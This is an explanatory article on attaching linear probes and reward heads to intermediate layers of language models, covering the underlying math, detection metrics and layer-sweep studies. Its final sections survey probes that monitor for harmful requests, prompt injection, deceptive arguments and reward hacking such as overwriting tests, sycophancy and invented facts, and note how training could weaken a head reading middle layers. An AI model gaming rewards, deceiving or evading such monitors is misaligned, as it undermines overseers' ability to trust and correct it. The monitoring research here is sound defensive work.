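# Attaching reward and monitoring heads to intermediate layers of a foundation model

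## How a head reads a model partway through

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on broad data, usually a lot of text, and then adapts to many uses. The model processes a text in a series of layers, each of which computes long lists of numbers, and it turns the last of them into its output. The earlier numbers also carry information about the text. A head is a small function added to the model, called the trunk, that converts some of these numbers into a score, such as how likely a request is to be dangerous or how good an answer is. Developers use heads to monitor a model in service and to grade its answers during training. Most heads read the end of the trunk, but a head can read any layer, and an earlier one works better for some purposes.

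### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The length of that list is the model's width. The running example here is the smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's description of its Llama 3 family. It has a width of 4,096, 32 layers and about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights).

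Each layer, or block, works on the token's vector in two steps. In the attention step, components called attention heads gather information from the token's own position and from earlier ones. (They are parts of the trunk and have nothing to do with the add-on heads above.) The feedforward step then processes each position by itself. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, as in the update rule that *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives:

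`u = h_(l−1) + attention(h_(l−1))`

`h_l = u + feedforward(u)`

Here `h_l` is the token's vector after layer l, also called its activation or hidden state. The residual stream is the running total from the embedding to the last layer. The equations are slightly simplified because real blocks also rescale the vector before each step uses it. This is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the additive form as schematic.

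The residual stream matters to anyone building a head because it is the only way layers pass information forward. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition. The activations at layer 16, across all tokens, therefore hold everything that layers 17 to 32 can use.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding, which gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. A final function turns these numbers into probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

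Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at the fifth token reflects only the first five. The last prompt token can attend to the whole prompt, which makes it a natural place to read. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026), the model's own unembedding reads the last prompt token after the final layer, and an add-on head reads the same token after an earlier layer.

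Layer numbers are hard to compare across models of different sizes. Layer 16 is halfway through the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 but only 13% of the way through the largest Llama 3 model, which has 126 layers. Researchers therefore often give a layer's relative depth, which is its position as a percentage of the total. Conventions for counting layers differ slightly. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) numbers them from zero, which puts 60% depth in a 32-layer model at the nineteenth block.

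### The two basic heads

The simplest head for detecting something, in the form that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, use to catch dangerous requests, is:

`score = sigmoid(w · f(h_l) + b)`

A text of 500 tokens has 500 activations at layer l, and the pooling rule f reduces them to one vector, for instance by averaging. The head multiplies each of the vector's 4,096 entries by the matching weight in w, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the sum measures how far the pooled activation points that way. The sigmoid function then maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88, and −2 becomes 0.12.

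To train the head, a developer collects labelled examples, runs them through the trunk and adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels. The trunk's weights stay fixed, and a head trained this way is called a probe. A probe serves as a monitor when its score triggers an action, such as blocking a response or sending it to a person for review.

Reward heads have a different usual form:

`r = w · norm(h_L) + b`

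This head reads the last token's hidden state after the final layer L and the final normalisation. It has no sigmoid, so the reward r can be any number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, presents a linear head on the last token's final hidden state as the standard design. This design goes back at least to the work behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The researchers removed the unembedding from a language model and trained the rest to output a single number.

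The InstructGPT team trained their reward model on comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and picks the better one. Training pushes `sigmoid(r_A − r_B)` towards the probability that people prefer A, so a reward 2 higher for A means a predicted chance of about 88% that a person prefers it. Because only the difference in reward matters, the comparisons don't determine the constant b. The team set it separately so that responses written by their human labellers had an average reward of zero.

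The two designs also differ in which weights are trained, although their formulas look alike. *CRISP* (2026), a reward model for cultural appropriateness, adds a randomly initialized linear head to trunks of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and trains all the weights, including the trunk's. Training therefore changes the final activations to suit the head. Training a probe changes only its own 4,097 parameters and leaves the trunk fixed, so the probe must find a direction that the trunk already uses.

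That direction is specific to the layer, so moving a head from the end of the model to the middle without retraining it generally fails. Ding and Zhang illustrated this with 80 yes-or-no questions in which the evidence in the prompt contradicted common sense. When they fed language models' intermediate activations through the final normalisation and unembedding, accuracy was close to chance (0.50 to 0.58). Probes that read layers 8 and 16 scored about 0.92 or more on the same questions, so the activations did contain the answer, but in a form that the output stage could not use.

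### What a linear head costs

A linear head on the running example has 4,096 weights and one constant, 4,097 parameters in all. Applying it to one token takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 8,000 operations.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token, or about 16 billion operations per token for the trunk. Attention adds more as the text gets longer. At 1,000 tokens it adds around 260 million operations, under 2% more. The trunk therefore does about two million times as much work on each token as the head does. A reward head needs even less computation because it runs once per response. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) averages its operations over the whole text and gets a few per token for texts of ordinary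 length.

All this assumes that the trunk is running anyway. A monitor on a deployed chatbot reads activations that the chatbot has to compute in order to answer. The alternative is a second model that reads the text afresh. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. The usual reward model doesn't save computation either, because it is a complete second model whose last step takes little compute. If it has 8 billion parameters, it needs its own 16 billion operations per token.

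### Counting catches and false alarms

A monitor outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it acts. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall, the share of harmful cases caught, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless cases flagged, is 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Yet more than half of the 189 flags are false alarms, because harmless requests are so much more common. Harmful requests are usually a far smaller share of real traffic, so developers care most about how a monitor behaves at very low false positive rates.

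Raising the threshold lowers both numbers. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A high AUROC on its own is weak evidence that a monitor is fit for deployment, because it can hide poor performance at low false positive rates. A detector that ranks 2% of harmless requests above every harmful one, and the rest below every harmful one, has an AUROC of 0.98 but catches no harmful requests at a false positive rate of 1%. Another detector might score 90% of harmful requests above every harmless one and guess on the rest. Its AUROC is lower, at 0.95, but it can catch 90% of harmful requests with no false positives. To address this, Cunningham and colleagues compute the area on a logarithmic scale, over false positive rates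 from 0.1% to 10%.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

A reward head can rank finished answers, and in reinforcement learning its scores are also used to train the model that wrote them. Besta and colleagues describe this process as a loop of generation, assessment and training. The model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model or some other check scores them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The loop then repeats with the updated model. The reward model has errors and normally stays fixed throughout, so over thousands of updates the model being trained can learn to write responses that score well because of those errors and not because they are good.

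The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, typically a stored copy from before reinforcement learning began. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes the quantity to maximise as the average of:

`reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)`

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero only when they are identical. Training code estimates it token by token from the difference in log-probabilities. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gave it 0.05, the difference is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, that token lowers the response's reward by 0.23. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. With β at zero, the objective doesn't refer to the original model, as *Binary Rewards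 and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

The KL term compares output probabilities and places no direct limit on activations. In principle, a model could keep predicting much the same tokens while its middle layers changed a good deal, so the KL term does not fully protect a head that reads those layers.

### Where linear probes came from

The idea of reading every layer with its own small classifier goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network that measure it without influencing it. The networks were image classifiers. In one of them, ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, they fitted a probe after each of 16 successive blocks. The probes' error rate fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, with one tiny increase along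 the way.

The probes did better and better at later layers, even though a later layer computes its values from an earlier one and so cannot contain more information about the image. Alain and Bengio's explanation was that a probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information, not how much information there is. Training directly pushes the last layer to make the categories easy to separate, and earlier layers become separable as a by-product.

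That explanation also shows why the result need not carry over. As Odonnat and colleagues point out, ResNet-50 had been trained for one task, and the probes tested that same task. They add that the final layer need not be the best one in a model meant to serve many tasks. A language model's last layer is trained to predict the next token, which is a different task from detecting dangerous requests, so experiments are needed to find the layer where a request's danger is easiest to read.

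Near the end of their paper, Alain and Bengio asked what would happen if one trained a network to make some of its layers less useful to probes. They noted that the probe would then no longer be a harmless instrument, because its reading would feed back into the model. Anyone who attaches a head today must similarly decide whether to let the trunk train on the head's reading. They also have to decide which layer to read and what to do with the reading (block a response, rank several, or hand out reward).

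## Why intermediate layers can be easier to read than the last

The rule that a later layer can't contain more information than an earlier one is a case of the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. Let Y be what a monitor needs to know, such as whether a request is dangerous, and let `H_l` be the activations of all the text's tokens after layer l. Then:

`I(Y; H_(l+1)) ≤ I(Y; H_l)`

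Here I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. The layer with the most information is not necessarily the best place for a head. The token embeddings at the bottom of the model contain at least as much information as any later layer, but a linear head on averaged embeddings can only detect which words occur, so it gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score.

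In principle, later layers also keep all the information in the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard language model gives any two different prompts different final vectors at the last token, except for a set of weights that random initialisation and ordinary training have zero probability of reaching. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same vector. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations by trying vocabulary items one position at a time until the vectors match. The proof assumes smooth functions and exact arithmetic, so heavy rounding could break the guarantee. Under these assumptions, every layer holds the whole prompt, and layers differ only in how easily a head can extract the information it needs.

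### What a small head can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines usable information, which measures how easily a given class of heads, such as all linear heads with a sigmoid, can predict a label from activations. It is the lowest average log loss that a head in the class can reach without the activations, minus the lowest it can reach with them. For example, if half of a set of requests are harmful, the best head without activations has an average log loss of 1 bit per request. If the best linear head on layer 16 reduces the loss to 0.3 bits, layer 16 has 0.7 bits of usable information for linear heads.

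Unlike mutual information, usable information can rise with depth. Suppose two entries of an activation, a and b, are each +1 or −1 at random, and a request is harmful exactly when they match. A linear head can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, and its log loss never beats guessing, so the usable information is zero. Suppose a feedforward step then writes the product a × b into a third entry. The product is +1 for every harmful request and −1 for every harmless one, so a head can classify every request correctly from this entry alone. The step makes existing information more usable without creating any, which is why, as *Data Checklist* (2024) notes, gains of this kind don't violate the data processing inequality. A later layer could subtract the product again, which would return the usable information to zero even though a and b would still be there.

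Heads that read a single token are an exception, because they can gain information with depth. Before the first layer, the question mark at the end of "How do I kill a Python process?" has the same embedding as the question mark at the end of any other question. Attention then brings in content from "kill" and "process". The last token's vector after layer 17 depends on every token's vector after layer 16, so the inequality does not apply to the last token alone. Nikolaou and colleagues use this mechanism in their proof to separate two prompts that differ early on, by setting one attention head so that the last position attends to the first difference. They also found that the smallest distances between prompts' last-token vectors grew with depth in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model.

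The exception also applies to averages, because the mean activation after layer 17 can't be computed from the mean after layer 16 alone. So there is good reason to avoid the first few layers in both common designs, reading the last token and averaging over tokens, and a different reason to avoid the last few.

### What the last layers do

Pretraining optimizes the last layer's vectors only for predicting the next token through the unembedding. At the end of "The committee met on", the vector has to make days and dates likely. It needs to carry the document's topic and tone only as far as they affect the next word.

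Attention heads in later layers also read a vector from the middle of the model when they process later tokens, so training shapes it to carry content that will be useful further along in the text. No attention head reads the output of the last layer. Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so content that the next word doesn't need can fade as later additions outweigh or partly cancel it. A linear head can still recover a faint direction, but it needs more examples.

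*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three phases across the depth of language models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. In about the first 20% of the layers, attention spreads widely and mixes information between tokens. From 20% to 85%, many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, which contributes almost nothing, so mixing largely stops. In the last 15%, attention becomes local and the model refines its output. Vectors from the second phase work best for tasks that need a general summary of a text, while text generation needs the full depth.

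If the effect comes from a mismatch between the training task and the head's task, it should appear outside language too. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) lists several cases. In networks trained to colour in images, middle layers worked better than the last for classifying images. The same was true of models trained to generate images piece by piece.

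### The compression account

The best-known evidence for language models comes from *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), which tested the output of every layer in several models as a representation of text on 32 tasks from a public benchmark. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token; BERT, which fills in masked words; and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16% depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle.

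The finding that an intermediate layer scores best on nearly every task is weaker evidence than it sounds. A 24-layer model has 23 intermediate layers and one last layer, so if all 24 were equally good and only noise separated their scores, an intermediate layer would still come first 96% of the time. The size of the gains is better evidence, as is the way average scores rise towards the middle layers and then fall.

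Only 10 of the 32 tasks involve training a classifier on the vectors. The rest, such as clustering documents or rating the similarity of sentences, compare the vectors directly by distance or angle. A few large but irrelevant entries can distort these comparisons, whereas a trained head can give those entries small weights. A monitor uses a trained head, so attaching it to a middle layer probably helps less than these averages suggest.

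To explain the pattern, Skean and colleagues propose that middle layers compress: they keep what matters about a text and drop low-level noise, before the last layers specialise in prediction. Their main measure is an entropy. Stack the vectors for a prompt's tokens into a matrix Z, compute the eigenvalues of Z times its transpose, and divide each by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. In the form the researchers mostly use, the entropy is:

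`S = −Σ p_i × log(p_i)`

Each share says how much of the tokens' total squared length lies along one direction. If four directions hold 25% each, S is 2 bits. If one holds 97% and the other three hold 1% each, S is about 0.24 bits, and the tokens nearly lie along a single line. Skean and colleagues call this prompt entropy. Their other measures include:

- dataset entropy, which applies the same formula to the average vectors of many prompts and so measures how spread out different prompts are
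- curvature, the average angle by which the path from one token's vector to the next changes direction
- three scores (InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME) for how well two garbled copies of a prompt match each other, where the garbling splits words and adds typing errors

In Pythia, prompt entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and rises again towards the last. The dip is deeper in larger Pythia models and grows during training. Entropy stays high in every layer of BERT and changes little across Mamba's layers, so Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each piece of its input from the pieces before it.

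They also found that all the measures track task performance across the layers of Pythia's 410-million-parameter version, with DiME tracking it most closely. The measures could therefore help developers choose a layer without labelled data. But quantities that change smoothly with depth tend to correlate whether or not one causes the other, and in BERT, LiDAR and dataset entropy tracked performance more closely than DiME did. When labels are available, it is better to test the layers directly.

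Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues explain the dip differently. In the middle of many models, the vector of the first token, usually a marker for the start of the text, grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its earlier length. They proved that one such vector forces the entropy down regardless of what the other tokens contain. For example, if the first vector in a 101-token prompt is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, its squared length is 10,000 times the other 100 combined. One direction then holds at least 99.99% of the total squared length, and the entropy is close to zero.

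In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, they tested the cause by removing what the first layer's feedforward step adds to the first token. The giant vector never formed, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

The dip mostly reflects one oversized vector, so it is poor evidence that the model has filtered noise out of the rest of the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still connect the compressed phase with good text representations. But the averages in the next experiments exclude start markers, so the oversized vector plays no direct part in the reading, and middle layers still keep an advantage.

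### Position within the layer

Odonnat and colleagues studied which layer to read and where inside that layer to read it. They fitted more than 144,000 linear probes, over 54,000 of them on language models. The language experiments covered 24 classification tasks in 31 languages and nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They averaged activations over the tokens of each text and fitted a logistic regression to the averages.

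Activations can be read at several points within a single layer, and Odonnat and colleagues tried eight. The two that matter most here are the residual stream at the end of the layer, which is what "the activation at layer l" normally means, and the output of the second normalisation, which rescales the stream between the attention and feedforward steps.

The table shows each model's average accuracy when reading from the usual point, the residual stream after the last layer. It also shows the change in percentage points from reading elsewhere. The final column uses each model's best combination of layer and position.

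| Model | Last layer, residual stream (%) | 60% depth, residual stream | 60% depth, second normalisation | Best position found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | +0.6 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | +0.1 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | +0.8 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
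| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | +0.8 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |

The large gains come from changing both the layer and the position read within it. Changing only the layer, while still reading the residual stream, helps little. At 60% depth, the change ranges from −1.1 to +1.3 points and averages about half a point. Even picking the best layer for each model recovers only 39% of the best possible gain. Reading the second normalisation at 60% depth gains 2.44 points on average and recovers 86%. Depth still matters, since the best layer of the residual stream beat the best position within the last layer for eight of the nine models.

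The normalisation's output contains almost the same information as its input stream, so the difference must come from scaling. In these models, the normalisation divides each token's vector by its typical entry size and multiplies every entry by a learned weight. This could help a probe. If one token's vector is 100 times as long as another's, the longer one dominates a plain average, but after normalisation they count about equally. The learned weights also shrink entries that the feedforward step doesn't need.

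A third possible explanation is the fitting procedure. The text probes used a fixed penalty on large weights and stopped after at most 100 iterations, and a regression under those limits fits poorly when entries have very different scales. Odonnat and colleagues rescaled every entry to the same mean and variance before fitting their image probes, but they describe no such step for text. Rescaling residual-stream activations before fitting a probe might therefore recover part of the 2.44 points. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. In any case, the model already computes the second normalisation, so reading it adds no computation.

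The effect also varied widely between tasks. Across the nine models, the second normalisation at 60% depth improved accuracy by 10.9 points on a set of Polish reviews and by 8.9 on Bulgarian shop reviews, but lowered it by 2.7 points on detecting sarcasm in Korean and by 2.2 on sorting tweets by topic. Overall, it helped on 21 of 24 tasks and in 78% of the 216 model-task combinations. The best depth was around 70% for Qwen3 and 50% for the other two model families.

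### From topic and sentiment to harm

None of the 24 tasks involves judging whether a text is harmful. Most are about the topic of a news story or the sentiment of a review, and a few are about things like clickbait or grammatical acceptability. One of the 32 tasks in Skean and colleagues' study is about toxic comments, but their headline result is an average over all 32. The difference between a request for help with a weapon and an innocent chemistry question may become easy to read at another depth, and only layer sweeps with safety labels can settle whether it does.

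The amount of training data is another difference. Odonnat and colleagues followed the benchmark's protocol, which trains each probe on 8 to 16 examples per label and repeats this ten times. With so few examples, probes do better on layers where the relevant direction stands out. A developer with thousands of labelled requests can find less prominent directions, so the gap between layers might shrink. The study also measured accuracy, whereas the metric that matters for a monitor is recall at a very low false positive rate.

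Odonnat and colleagues found the best position for each model by comparing test scores, and they call the result an "oracle" because a real user could not do the same. A 32-layer model gave them 256 positions to choose from, so some of the best position's lead is luck. They also chose their general rule, 60% depth and the second normalisation, after seeing the test results. That choice is less likely to reflect luck, because the same rule works for nine models and most tasks, but 86% of the best gain is still too much to expect from it on a new task. The safe procedure is to choose the layer on one set of labelled examples and measure its performance on another.

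### Unfamiliar inputs and fine-tuning

The image half of Odonnat and colleagues' study covers 15 models and 18 datasets, and its results differ from those for text. The best fixed choice was the last layer, read inside the feedforward step. That step usually expands the vector to several times its width, applies a non-linear function and shrinks it again. The probe reads the wide vector after the non-linear function. This position beat the usual one in 64% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, and recovered 42% of the best possible gain. The extra width alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the equally wide vector just before the non-linear function did worse than the residual stream. But in one 86-million-parameter model, reading from this position cut average accuracy from 61.8% to 55.2%.

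Skean and colleagues found that in most image models accuracy rises all the way to the last layer. The exception was AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch as a language model predicts tokens, so they concluded that autoregressive training is the driving factor. It can't be the only factor, because training a model to colour in images is not autoregressive and also produces models whose middle layers classify best. Skean and colleagues also tested their image models on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs of everyday objects and animals, which is close to what many such models train on.

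Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on less familiar versions with noise, blur, snow or altered contrast. As the damage got worse, the best depth moved earlier and the advantage of the best position grew. A better position also helped more on datasets where the usual probe made more errors (rank correlation 0.87). They cite earlier work on a "tunnel effect", in which a network's later layers squeeze together categories that were already separable and so handle unfamiliar data worse.

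A deployed monitor faces a similar problem because users write requests unlike any in its training set. If the result carries over from images, a head that works best at the end of the model on familiar test data could work better at a somewhat earlier layer in deployment. Odonnat and colleagues did not run the corruption experiment on language models.

Fine-tuning can make the last layers easier to read than the intermediate ones. One study probed every layer of an image model pretrained on 14 million pictures, then fine-tuned the model separately on four datasets and probed it again. Before fine-tuning, intermediate layers did best on the corrupted images. Afterwards, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers on all four datasets. This matches what Alain and Bengio saw in ResNet-50, and it supports the mismatch explanation, since the last layers became a good place to read once the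 model was trained on the same task as the head.

Removing a model's last layers before fine-tuning can also improve its predictions. *Unlocking Chemical Insights* (Pinto, 2025) tested five models of molecules on predicting 22 drug properties, such as toxicity. With the model fixed, some intermediate layer beat the last in 81% of cases, by 5.4% on average. Pinto then removed all the layers above a given one and fine-tuned the rest together with a small head. The best shortened model beat the complete one in 71% of cases, by 8.5% on average.

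These percentages should be read with the same caution as those for language models. The five models have between 4 and 15 layers, and if all layers were equally good, an intermediate one would come first by chance about 84% of the time. The fine-tuning results come from a single run for each setting. But the layers that did well with the model fixed also tended to do well after fine-tuning, which is hard to explain by chance. Developers can therefore shortlist cut-off points with little compute by testing layers with the model fixed.

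Pinto's experiment and the one on images test different things. Odonnat and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model with the head on its last layer and then examined the intermediate layers, while Pinto trained each shortened model so that its last remaining layer suited the head. Pinto's setup is closer to a reward model whose trunk is trained along with the head than to a probe on a fixed trunk.

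## Which depth works best for safety signals

Heads that detect safety problems usually work best in the middle of a model or somewhat later, as heads for topic and sentiment do. Published gains over the last layer are small, and some tests show none. Changing the training data often makes a much bigger difference than changing the layer.

The studies behind these findings look for different things. In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) detected harmful messages and prompt injections, which they define as attempts to change the behaviour set by a chatbot's operator. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a bad answer could do real damage, such as requests for medical advice. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues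 (2025) had models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and trained probes to tell the honest arguments from the deceptive ones.

Reward hacking means scoring well in training by exploiting a flaw in how answers are graded. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built probes for three forms of it: overwriting the tests that check a program, agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis (a case of sycophancy), and padding biographies with invented facts (hallucination). The probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) also target hallucination, flagging invented names, dates and citations in long answers.

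| Signal | Study | Model and number of layers | Data | Best depth | Gain over the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | Sawtell and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, 24 | 5,000 chat messages | 21%, 50% and 100% tied | 0.00 (F1) |
| Harmful messages | Sawtell and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 1B, 16 | Same | 44% | 0.02 (F1) |
| Harmful messages | Sawtell and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 8B, 32 | Same | 38% | 0.02 (F1) |
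| Prompt injection | Sawtell and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, 24 | 5,000 pairs of operator and user prompts | 50% | 0.01 (F1) |
| Prompt injection | Sawtell and colleagues | DeBERTa v3, 12 | Same | 67% and 83% tied | 0.04 (F1) |
| High-stakes conversations | McKenzie and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, 80 | About 8,000 synthetic texts | 38% | No number; slow decline after the peak |
| Deception | Boxo and colleagues | Six models based on Qwen 2.5, 28 to 48 | Arguments about exam questions | About 67% | No number; slight decline after the peak |
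| Reward hacking (overwritten tests) | Wong and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, 36 | Answers to coding problems | 61% | No number |
| Sycophancy | Wong and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, 36 | Answers to patients | 50% | No number |
| Hallucination | Wong and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, 36 | Short biographies | 50% | No number |
| Hallucination | Obeso and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 32; Llama 3.3 70B, 80 | Long factual answers | Fixed at about 95% | No comparison |

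F1 balances recall against precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. When half the cases are harmful, F1 is usually close to accuracy. Llama Guard is a family of models that Meta fine-tuned to recognise harmful content. The company ProtectAI fine-tuned the DeBERTa model to recognise prompt injections.

### A linear head on a shortened model

Sawtell and colleagues published their study in December 2024, when GPT-4o was one of the strongest general-purpose models. They wanted a safety filter that needed little computing power and few labelled examples, so they trained a linear head on the activations of each layer of several small models. They call it a penalised logistic regression, but the software they used fits a least-squares version. With y equal to +1 for one class and −1 for the other, it finds the weights that minimise:

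`Σ (w · h_l + b − y)² + 10 × ‖w‖²`

The sum runs over the training examples. The last term keeps the weights small, which helps when there are fewer examples than weights. Qwen 2.5 0.5B has a width of 896, so its head has 897 parameters.

A head halfway through Qwen 2.5 0.5B beat GPT-4o's F1 of 0.82 on harmful messages after 15 training examples, and its F1 of 0.92 on prompt injections after 55. With more examples, up to 3,000, the head reached 0.95 on harmful messages and 0.98 on prompt injections. Llama Guard's own classifications scored only 0.65 (1B) and 0.71 (8B) on the harmful messages.

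The comparison with GPT-4o gives the small heads an advantage. They were trained on examples from the datasets they were tested on, so they learned each dataset's criteria for harm, while GPT-4o had only a prompt. All the harmful messages also came from one collection and all the harmless ones from another, so a head could do well partly by telling the collections apart. That may be why five layers of Qwen were enough to reach 0.95.

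Depth made the most difference when examples were scarce. To beat GPT-4o at detecting prompt injections, a head halfway through Qwen needed 55 examples, while one on the last layer needed 1,000. On DeBERTa, a head needed 75 examples at layer 10 and 2,000 at the last layer. This would make sense if the relevant direction is still present at the last layer but weaker. But for harmful messages, a head on the last layer of the smaller Llama Guard model needed 15 examples to beat GPT-4o, while one on the layer with the best final score needed 55.

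The DeBERTa model has the largest last-layer deficit in the table. This is also surprising because the model was fine-tuned to detect prompt injections, which should make its last layer a good place to read for that task. A likely explanation is that its last layers had adapted to the particular injections in the training data. On the new dataset, the model's own predictions scored only 0.73, while a new head on layer 8 or 10 reached 0.98.

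### Why the layers above the head can go

Layers 13 to 24 of Qwen 2.5 0.5B run after layer 12, so they can't affect a head that reads layer 12's output. A developer who wants only the head's score can delete those layers and the unembedding without changing the score. Other kinds of pruning remove parts that affect the output, so the developer often has to retrain the model to recover the lost accuracy.

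Keeping 12 of the 24 layers leaves 64% of the parameters rather than half, because the embedding table has to stay and holds about 28% of the full model's parameters. But looking up an embedding takes almost no computation, so the computation needed to run the model falls by roughly half.

Removing the layers above a head saves compute only if the model serves solely as a classifier. If the same model also has to answer the user, the upper layers must run anyway. With several heads at different depths, the developer has to keep every layer up to the highest head.

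### Flat and contrary results

When Sawtell and colleagues used their heads to classify the type of harm, the last layer did better than it had on the yes-or-no question. They tested three models with 6, 16 and 65 categories of harm (plus "safe"), for nine comparisons. Among the layers they report, the last was best in four, tied for best in three and worse than another layer in two. They conclude that no depth was clearly best for this task.

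The best depth also differs between models given the same task. Sawtell and colleagues place peak performance roughly 50 to 75% of the way through a model's layers, but both Llama Guard models peaked earlier on harmful messages. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found that probe quality stayed high through the final layer.

Obeso and colleagues got useful results from linear probes near the end of the model, though an earlier layer might have done better. Their probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.87 on the 70-billion one. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on the same hallucination dataset, and the best of their five candidate layers was halfway through the model. The two results don't conflict, because Wong and colleagues used a different trunk and head.

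High-stakes conversations were easiest to detect at 38% depth and deceptive arguments at about 67%. This may be because the stakes often follow from the topic, whereas spotting a deceptive argument requires the model to work out the right answer first. But the two results come from separate studies that used different models and pooling rules, and those differences may explain the whole gap.

Model size mattered more than depth in the deception study. Accuracy in the early layers was close to chance (50%). Probes on 1.5-billion-parameter models did little better than chance at any depth, while probes on ordinary models with 7 and 14 billion parameters peaked at 70 to 80%. Probes on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason step by step passed 90%. Moving the head can't help if no layer of the trunk represents the distinction. Boxo and colleagues warn that a model told to defend a wrong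 answer may not behave like one that deceives without being told to.

### When training data matters more than depth

Wong and colleagues trained probes at layers 9, 18, 22, 27 and 35 of Qwen3 4B's 36 layers and kept the best one for each behaviour. They used two kinds of training data. The in-domain data consisted of answers to the same kinds of prompt as in the test, some from models that had learned the reward hack. The other data targeted a similar behaviour in an unrelated setting, which is often all a developer has before a new problem appears.

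| Behaviour | In-domain data: best layer | AUROC | Data from another domain | Best layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting tests | 22 (61%) | 0.983 | Four deception and sycophancy datasets | 22 (61%) | 0.84 |
| Sycophancy to patients | 18 (50%) | 0.911 | Chats with a model told to be sycophantic | 27 (75%) | 0.65 |
| Invented biographical facts | 18 (50%) | 0.918 | Hallucinations labelled by Obeso and colleagues | 18 (50%) | 0.68 |

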